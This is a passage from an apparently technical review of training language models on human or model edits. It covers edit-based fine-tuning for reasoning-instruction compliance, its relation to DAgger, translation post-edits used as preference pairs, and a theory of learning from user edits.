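| Edits only, no KL term | 85 | 94 | 30 |
| Edits only, with KL term | 87 | 96.6 | 68.4 |

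The KL term accounts for only about 2 of the 47 points gained on ReasonIF, so it can't explain the main result. On unseen instructions, however, it accounts for 38 of the 63 points gained. Results on those instructions also varied more between training runs without the KL term, with a standard deviation of 8 points compared with 0.4.

This test covered compliance but not mathematics, so the KL term may still partly explain why edit-based training did so little damage on IMO-AnswerBench. Evidence from other tasks suggests such a term isn't always needed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO and found that removing the KL term made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. That result may not carry over to edit-based training, because GRPO trains on the model's own samples, while edits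 introduce tokens the model didn't choose.

### What imitating GPT-5 cost

SFT on GPT-5's traces produced good compliance but lowered accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench from 61% to 43%, a loss of about 72 problems out of 400. On ReasonIF's own questions, which come from the same sources as the training data, accuracy without the reasoning instruction fell only from 96% to 94%. The KL penalty in this baseline applied to a separate set of general prompts and evidently didn't preserve the model's math ability.

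Yakovleva and colleagues blame the difference between how GPT-5 and Qwen3 reason. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how such a difference could do harm. Ordinary SFT data contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability at points where it strongly predicts something else. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's pilot experiment. GPT-5's traces probably contain many such tokens.

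An edited token may well be such a token too, because a model about to reason in English is confident in its English word, and the edit replaces that word with a Chinese one. Edit-based training therefore concentrates the loss on the kind of token that seems to cause forgetting, yet the model's score on IMO-AnswerBench fell by only 4 points offline and 2 online. This is probably because the edited tokens are very few and all train the model to do much the same thing, while the conflicts in GPT-5's traces pull the model away from its own reasoning in many different places.

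GPT-5's training traces may also have been worse than Qwen3's own. Kwon and colleagues left proprietary models out of their benchmark because developers don't release the models' private reasoning, so GPT-5's traces were probably reasoning that it wrote on request. That reasoning may have been shorter or less exploratory than Qwen3's.

SFT on the edited traces didn't reduce accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, but the model learned much less. Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they lowered the learning rate in SFT. The model forgot less but never reached the same performance on the target task, even with more passes over the data.

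### Why GRPO fell behind

GRPO reached 64%, although it was rewarded for the same compliance that the test measures. The results for each instruction suggest why. The table shows Qwen3-32B's compliance on ReasonIF, in percent.

| Instruction | Before training | GRPO | Edits only, offline | Edits only, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 44 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| No commas | 26 | 97 | 94 | 99 |
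| Disclaimer | 7 | 77 | 79 | 94 |
| Word limit | 0 | 65 | 99.9 | 99 |
| Capitals only | 0 | 38 | 70 | 96 |
| JSON | 0 | 0 | 75 | 95 |

GRPO did about as well as offline edits on the three instructions that the untrained model sometimes followed, but worse on the three it never followed. GRPO learns nothing when every sampled trace fails, which probably happened with JSON. For capitals, the standard deviation between runs was 29 points, which suggests that success depended on whether a run happened to produce a compliant trace early.

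For Qwen3, the advantage of offline edits over GRPO seems to come mostly from giving the model text it would never have written, rather than from better credit assignment. Nemotron fits this explanation less well. It already followed language instructions 27% of the time before training, so GRPO should have had compliant responses to reinforce, yet the rate stayed at 27%.

### A preference version that remains untested

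Yakovleva and colleagues didn't train a model with their DPO loss, which compares each replacement with the original span. The DPO loss would explicitly lower the probability of the original text, unlike the loss they used.

For a one-token edit, the difference may be small at first. Suppose the model gives its original token a probability of 0.90, the replacement 0.02 and all other tokens 0.08 in total. The table shows the push on each logit, without the factor that scales the whole DPO update.

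| Token | Imitation loss | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | +0.98 | +1 |
| Original | −0.90 | −1 |
| All others together | −0.08 | 0 |

When the model was confident in its mistake, the imitation loss has nearly the same effect as DPO, because raising the probability of the edited token mostly lowers the probability of the original one. The two would differ more if the original token had been one of many plausible choices.

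DPO and the imitation loss would also behave differently later in training. DPO could cause likelihood displacement, as it did with "No" and "Never", so a model trained to prefer a Chinese word to an English one might start reasoning in a third language. The imitation loss doesn't have this problem, because it keeps falling only if the replacement becomes more likely.

### Fresh edits and unseen instructions

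Online edits raised compliance on ReasonIF from 87% to 97%, with most of the gain coming from the instructions on capitals, JSON and disclaimers. This makes sense because new edits target the mistakes the model still makes, while old edits correct mistakes it may no longer make.

However, the online version followed unseen instructions only 34% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the offline version. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that later online edits mostly correct the remaining violations of the six training instructions, while the offline edits still cover the full range of the original model's failures. This would make the online model more specialised.

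The results could also reflect how far the model drifted from its starting point. GRPO and the offline version without a KL term both scored about 30% on the unseen instructions, with similarly large differences between runs. These two methods use different data, but both, like the online version, may have let the model drift further. The online version had a KL term, but its learning rate stayed constant while the offline version's declined, which could have allowed more drift. An offline run with a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

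### The link to DAgger

Online edits resemble Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an older imitation learning method introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). In ordinary imitation learning, a learner trains on situations that an expert reached. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the training data.

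Ross and colleagues showed the problem with a kart-racing game. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't improve the learner, because the expert stayed on the track and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

If an ordinary imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert encounters, its expected number of extra mistakes over $T$ steps can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where more follow. With DAgger, the number grows like $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself encounters, and $u$ is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. For $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, these expressions give 10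 and 0.2.

The advantage depends on how one measures the cost of the labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. With the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss in SFT, ordinary imitation of a deterministic expert needs no more complete demonstrations than DAgger does in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled steps instead of whole demonstrations, which is closer to how edits work. In their analysis, labeling the learner's own steps has the better guarantee if

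$$c < \frac{R}{\mu},$$

where $c$ is the cost of such a label relative to one step of an expert demonstration, $R$ is the highest possible total reward and $\mu$ is the most that a single mistake can lose if the expert takes over. If $R$ is 100 and $\mu$ is 2, the labels are worth having at up to 50 times the price.

This theory gives little reason to expect edits to help with some of the instructions in ReasonIF. When an instruction bans commas, a single comma makes the whole trace fail, and even a perfect expert can't undo it, so $\mu$ equals $R$. The theory would then favour labels on the learner's own steps only if they cost less than demonstrations, which Li and Zhang assume they never do. Edits must succeed on such instructions for another reason, perhaps because the editor labels exactly the steps where the model goes wrong, while the method that Li and Zhang analyse picks steps at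 random.

DAgger lets the learner continue after an error, so the expert's labels teach it how to recover. In the editing loop, the editor removes the error before the model continues, so training teaches the model to avoid a mistake but not to detect and correct one it has already made.

DAgger also has the expert label every step. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that this is a poor fit for language-model agents, because the effects of an action may become clear only later and the teacher can also be wrong. Its method corrects only the first error, as edit-based training does.

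Labeling every step can still work for such agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small Qwen3 models to fix software bugs, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. The student and teacher took turns at random, the teacher labeled every turn, and its share of the turns shrank during training. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the results were as follows:

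| Training | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

They also measured distribution shift directly, as the average KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions on the student's own attempts. With SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

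*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports the best-controlled test of where labels should come from. A robot learned to retrieve objects from clutter using 26,373 labels in each condition. It succeeded in 66.7% of scenes when the labels came from situations the expert encountered, and in 87.8% when they came from situations the robot encountered itself. Using four times as many labels from the expert's situations raised success only to 78.8%. Yakovleva and colleagues have no equivalent test, since both their offline and online edits start from the model's own traces.

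### From obeying instructions to better answers

Yakovleva and colleagues also taught the model a procedure that, unlike writing without commas, might improve its answers. The model had to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if the review found a violation. They used the online version and tested it on IFEval, whose prompts set checkable requirements such as avoiding certain words.

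GPT-5.4 edited the outputs, restoring missing parts of the procedure and also correcting reviews that overlooked a violation and revisions that didn't fix one. Each of the roughly 3,000 training prompts had one requirement from one of three categories. The table shows the percentage of requirements met.

| Requirements | Before training | After training, procedure not requested | After training, procedure requested |
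|---|---|---|---|
| Trained categories, one per prompt | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Trained categories, several per prompt | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| Other categories, one per prompt | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Other categories, several per prompt | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The untrained model never completed the procedure when asked, and the trained one did so in 92% of its responses. For single requirements from the trained categories, the total gain was 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 19. On other categories the procedure didn't help, and the small declines could be due to chance. All these figures come from a single training run.

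The model learned from the edits to act on a review much more reliably than it learned to find mistakes. It flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so it repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts.

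## Edits made by translators and users in ordinary work

In most of the cases so far, people edited a model's output to train a model, as the paid annotators did when they corrected image descriptions for RLHF-V. Translators and users of writing assistants edit because they need a usable text. Their edits cost a developer nothing extra, but nobody designed them as training data.

### A translator's correction as a preference

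Translation companies often have a person correct a machine translation, which is called post-editing. They usually publish the corrected text and discard the machine's version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the discarded version is worth keeping because the two texts form a preference pair. Someone ranking two finished translations may struggle if one is more fluent and the other more faithful, whereas a post-editor writes the second translation specifically to improve on the first.

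They also argue that such preferences are more reliable than rankings, citing *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, which Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published in 2018. That study measured how well people agreed when they rated translations from 1 to 5 or compared them in pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Ratings had clearly higher agreement, 0.51 against 0.39, only after the researchers adjusted for each person's use of the scale and kept the most self-consistent raters. The study shows that people often disagree about translations, but it does not show that post-editors disagree less.

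### Combining imitation with a preference loss

Berger and colleagues trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 post-edited translations from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. Other systems had produced the original translations, so neither the originals nor the edited versions came from Tower-Base.

They used a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is

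$$\Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the corrected translation's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the original translation. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$. IPO's fixed target suits post-edits, where the corrected text is always preferred and nothing else would stop the gap from growing.

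The table shows quality scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that grades translations, used here without reference translations. It also shows how often the trained model gave the correction a higher probability per token than the faulty original, counting only test pairs where the translator had made a change.

| Text or training | German: quality | German: correction likelier (%) | Russian: quality | Russian: correction likelier (%) |
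|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.47 | | 91.35 | |
| Human corrections | 97.01 | | 93.78 | |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 57.8 | 65.07 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 61.7 | 93.55 | 57.2 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 68.3 | 72.90 | 62.3 |
| IPO and SFT in one loss | 97.51 | 67.6 | 93.73 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 69.9 | 94.40 | 63.0 |
| SFT, then both in one loss | 97.57 | 69.3 | 94.76 | 68.4 |

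SFT brought the model roughly level with the human corrections, and preference training after SFT improved it slightly further. The same kind of metric was used to choose when to stop training, which could inflate these scores, but the models trained in two phases also scored better on a separate metric, MetricX. Those models had more training than the others, so the order of the phases may not explain all of their advantage.

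Before training, Tower-Base often responded to Russian translation prompts by translating the instruction instead of the sentence. Training with a preference loss alone (IPO) taught it to rank two Russian translations but didn't reliably teach it to write one.

SFT made the German corrections more likely, but it also made the faulty originals more likely, which the model never trained on. In Russian, it raised the likelihood of the originals more than that of the corrections. IPO alone made both the German corrections and the originals less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Running IPO after SFT made the German corrections more likely than before training, while the originals stayed near or below their starting likelihood.

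Berger and colleagues describe SFT as moving corrections to the top of the model's possible outputs and IPO as reordering outputs. Their measurements compare each correction only with the original translation, so they don't show where it ranks among all possible outputs. Even the best German model gave the faulty translation a higher probability than the correction in about 30% of pairs.

The fixed gap probably made little difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, but Berger and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over tokens, and IPO widened the average gap on the German test set by only about 0.09. The loss was therefore still pushing at almost full strength when training stopped, and its push on the correction was about ten times as strong as that of an SFT term with a weight of 1.

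### Training only on the corrected term

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025), reports that the preference term could overwhelm the SFT term and changes the loss to prevent this. It uses 123,518 corrections from the software company SAP in which a translator had replaced one valid German term with another. For example, the company's dictionary lists 27 translations of "transfer", and the right one depends on whether the text is about goods, data or a phone call.

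After supervised fine-tuning on the corrected sentences, a 7-billion-parameter model used the translator's exact term 53.7% of the time. Further training with the loss only on the term raised this to 56.1% but significantly lowered general translation quality. Training with imitation and preference losses on both the term and the whole sentence gave the best result, 56.3%, without significantly lowering quality.

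These gains are tiny compared with those of Yakovleva and colleagues, who more than doubled compliance by restricting the loss to edited words. Each of their instructions had one clear rule, whereas SAP's translators differ in which term they use, and a model can't predict a choice that depends on who edited the sentence.

### Corrections of an older system

Post-edits also go out of date. A company may have years of corrections to one translation system when it switches to a new one whose output is already better than most of the corrected text. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter open model, on 24,000 English-to-Hindi post-edits of older systems' output, selected for improvements in style and punctuation.

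The table shows the change in the share of test translations that passed all seven quality checks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

| Training | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.4 |
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 |
| APO-down | +0.6 |
| APO-down, protecting the model's own translation | +7.4 |
| The same, with a KL term at every token (StalePO) | +14.9 |

APO-down, the anchored loss meant for preferred answers that are worse than the model's own, helped here only when combined with a penalty for making the model's original translation less likely. Professional translators confirmed the final result on a smaller sample, finding a gain of 13.8 points. But the model's accuracy on the automatic check fell by 5.4 points because it sometimes simplified too much.

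The corrections were closer to the old system's output than to the new model's, differing by about 0.43 edits per word on average, compared with 0.52. A lightly edited text is close only to the output of the model that wrote the original, so post-edits lose that advantage when a company changes models.

### Three signals from one edit

Misra and colleagues developed a theory of learning from edits by users of writing and coding assistants. Each record contains a request $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the user's edited version $y'$. It offers three training signals:

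- The edited text is an example to imitate with SFT.
- The edited text and the original form a preference pair for DPO.
- The edit distance between them is a cost, which reinforcement learning can reduce.

The use of edit distance as a penalty comes from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They aimed to minimise the total number of tokens the user had to change over a series of requests. They had the model infer a description of the user's preferences, such as "bullet points, brief", from past edits and added that description to later prompts, without training the model.

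### The balance equation

DPO assumes that a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a user who edits never makes a choice between two given answers. Misra and colleagues close this gap with an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns answer $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, which minimises the expected edit cost plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The balance equation is

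$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If the ideal policy writes short emails four times as often as long ones, users must shorten long emails at four times the rate at which they lengthen short ones.

The same two texts can enter the data in two ways, depending on which one the model wrote. The chance that $y'$ is the edited version is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x,y')} = \sigma\Big(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\Big),$$

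where $c$ is the expected edit cost of an answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative cost as the reward.

Suppose the model writes a long email 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. Users shorten 40% of the long emails and lengthen 10% of the short ones. Out of 100 emails, 36 go from long to short and 1 goes from short to long, so the short version is the preferred one in 36 times as many pairs. This ratio overstates the users' preference because the model wrote nine times as many long emails as short ones. DPO measures both versions relative to the reference model, and this divides out the factor of nine and leaves the correct ratio of four.

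(The paper prints the last formula without dividing by $\beta$. With the division, DPO recovers the ideal policy exactly only if its own constant is 1, while the experiments used 0.1 or 0.5, which exaggerates preferences.)

The equation is less plausible for factual errors. Nobody who reads "Canberra" changes it to "Sydney", so the ideal policy would have to give "Sydney" zero probability, which a language model can't do. DPO has no finite target for the gap in such edits, so Berger and colleagues chose IPO.

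### What each learner needs

The guarantee for DPO also needs a coverage assumption, because a policy may rank the pairs in the data correctly and still be wrong about answers it starts to write later. The policy's average error on pairs containing its own answers must be at most $C$ times its error on pairs containing the reference model's answers. In both cases, the other answer comes from the ideal policy. Real edits can fall well short of that ideal, so a dataset of edits may cover less than the guarantee assumes.

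For imitation, the important quantity is $\gamma$, the smallest chance that a user turns an answer into the ideal one in a single edit. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of edits each learner needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's performance is as follows:

| Learner | Edits needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | an extra error of up to about $(1-\gamma)D$, which more data can't remove |
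| DPO | $C/(\beta^2 s^2 \varepsilon^2)$ | poor coverage, or large implicit rewards |
| Cost model and reinforcement learning | $(1 + C_*^2 d)/\varepsilon^2$ | a complicated cost, or ideal answers that the model rarely writes |

$D$ is the distance between the starting policy and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $D$ is 0.8, the leftover error from SFT is proportional to 0.08 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and to 0.72 when $\gamma$ is 0.1. In the DPO row, $s$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at the largest reward gap allowed. The slope shrinks quickly as that gap grows, and increasing the gap from 0 to 5 makes the bound about 1,400 times larger. In the last row, $d$ measures how complex the cost model is, and $C_*^2$ is large when the ideal policy often produces answers that are rare under the reference model.

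The cost learner first fits a model that predicts how much users will edit an answer. It then trains the policy to reduce the highest amount of editing consistent with the data, so that the policy can't exploit answers for which that amount is uncertain. The learner's guarantee doesn't rely on the balance equation.

### A half-repaired answer

Suppose a user wants brief, bulleted summaries. The model uses bullet points in 10% of its summaries and is brief in 10%, independently, so only 1% have both qualities. When a summary has neither, the user fixes only one of the two faults, chosen at random.

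Half of these edited summaries have bullet points and half are brief, but none have both features. A model that imitates them and learns the two features separately will use each one half the time. It will combine them in 25% of its summaries, and more edits of the same kind won't raise that share.

DPO learns from the direction of each edit. The preferred response is always the one with bullet points when a pair differs in them, and the shorter one when a pair differs in length. To go from using each feature 10% of the time to 90%, and so both together 81% of the time, the model has to multiply the odds of each by 81. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is then 0.44 and the factor that scales the update has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.39, so DPO keeps changing the model well past the point where imitation stops.

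The same property can make DPO overshoot. Bullet points are either there or not, but a summary can always be shorter, and none of the pairs show when it is short enough.

The number of tokens changed is also an unreliable measure of an answer's quality when users leave some errors unfixed. If a full repair would change 60 tokens and the user changes 30, the answer appears to need half as much editing as it did.

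Imitation can keep improving the model if users edit the new model's answers too, because those edits fix faults that remained after the first round. Misra and colleagues prove that each round of imitating fresh edits multiplies the distance to the ideal policy by $1-\gamma$, apart from sampling error. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, about 11% of the distance remains after ten rounds. They didn't test this, but a product with many users could collect the data quickly. The coding tool company Cursor reports that its Composer model usually receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

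### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summarising documents and writing emails, two tasks that Gao and colleagues had designed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the summaries and emails, and Qwen3-32B simulated a user who edited them according to hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document. A "strong" user edited for all the relevant preferences, and a "weak" user edited for a random selection of them. Each kind of user made 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails.

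They also tried two combinations. One adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss. The other trains all three models and chooses between them during use, favouring those whose answers have needed less editing but still trying the others. They didn't run the cost learner because it was too hard to implement.

The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's answer, so lower is better. The test always used the strong user, in three runs of 200 requests each.

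| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on complete repairs greatly reduced how much editing the summaries needed, while SFT on partial repairs barely helped.

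The evidence that DPO works better than SFT with partial repairs is mixed. It clearly did for emails, but for summaries its lead was smaller than the variation between SFT runs, and it disappeared when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was the test user (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT). Training with DPO on data from the strong user also made summaries worse, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

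Combining the SFT and DPO losses worked far better for summaries than either loss alone, as it did for Berger and colleagues' translations. But it helped little for emails with the weak user, where DPO alone was much better. One possible reason is that the researchers chose each method's settings by how well the model predicted held-out edits. With a weak user, this favors settings that make the model better at predicting half-repaired text.

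Misra and colleagues favour choosing among the three models during use because this had the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best method, but the margin was negligible (0.159 compared with 0.161 for the combined loss). For emails with the strong user, it scored slightly worse than all three models, which can only be chance.

### What people leave unedited

Simulated users may edit too much. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, playing a user, always edited an answer, even one that already met its preferences, so they had to ask it first whether it was satisfied. Real people seem to edit too little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, but their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated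 Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) usually found the AI's first draft of feedback "good enough" and preferred making small changes to asking for a new draft.

An untouched answer is ambiguous because the user may have liked it, missed its faults, or had no time to fix them. More than half of the Russian translations in Berger and colleagues' training data had no edits. If an untouched answer is poor, SFT trains the model to imitate it, and a cost model learns to score it as perfect. DPO neither reinforces the fault nor corrects it, because the original and edited texts are identical and their gradients cancel.

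Edits also depend on the draft and the circumstances. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found that professional translators produced poorer corrections when the machine translation was poorer. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that whether highlighting likely errors helps professional post-editors depends on the subject, the language and how fast the editor works. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) cautions against treating every edit clinicians make to AI-written medical documentation as correct.

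A developer can avoid some of these gaps by paying people to edit. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared answers from two models and, for some prompts, improved the better one by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this gave three ranked answers, with the edited one first, and Meta used them to train its reward model.

Meta's developers left formatting tokens, which appear in both the preferred and the rejected answers, out of the DPO loss. Training to make the same tokens both more and less likely seemed to cause repeated endings and answers that stopped abruptly. They also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely.
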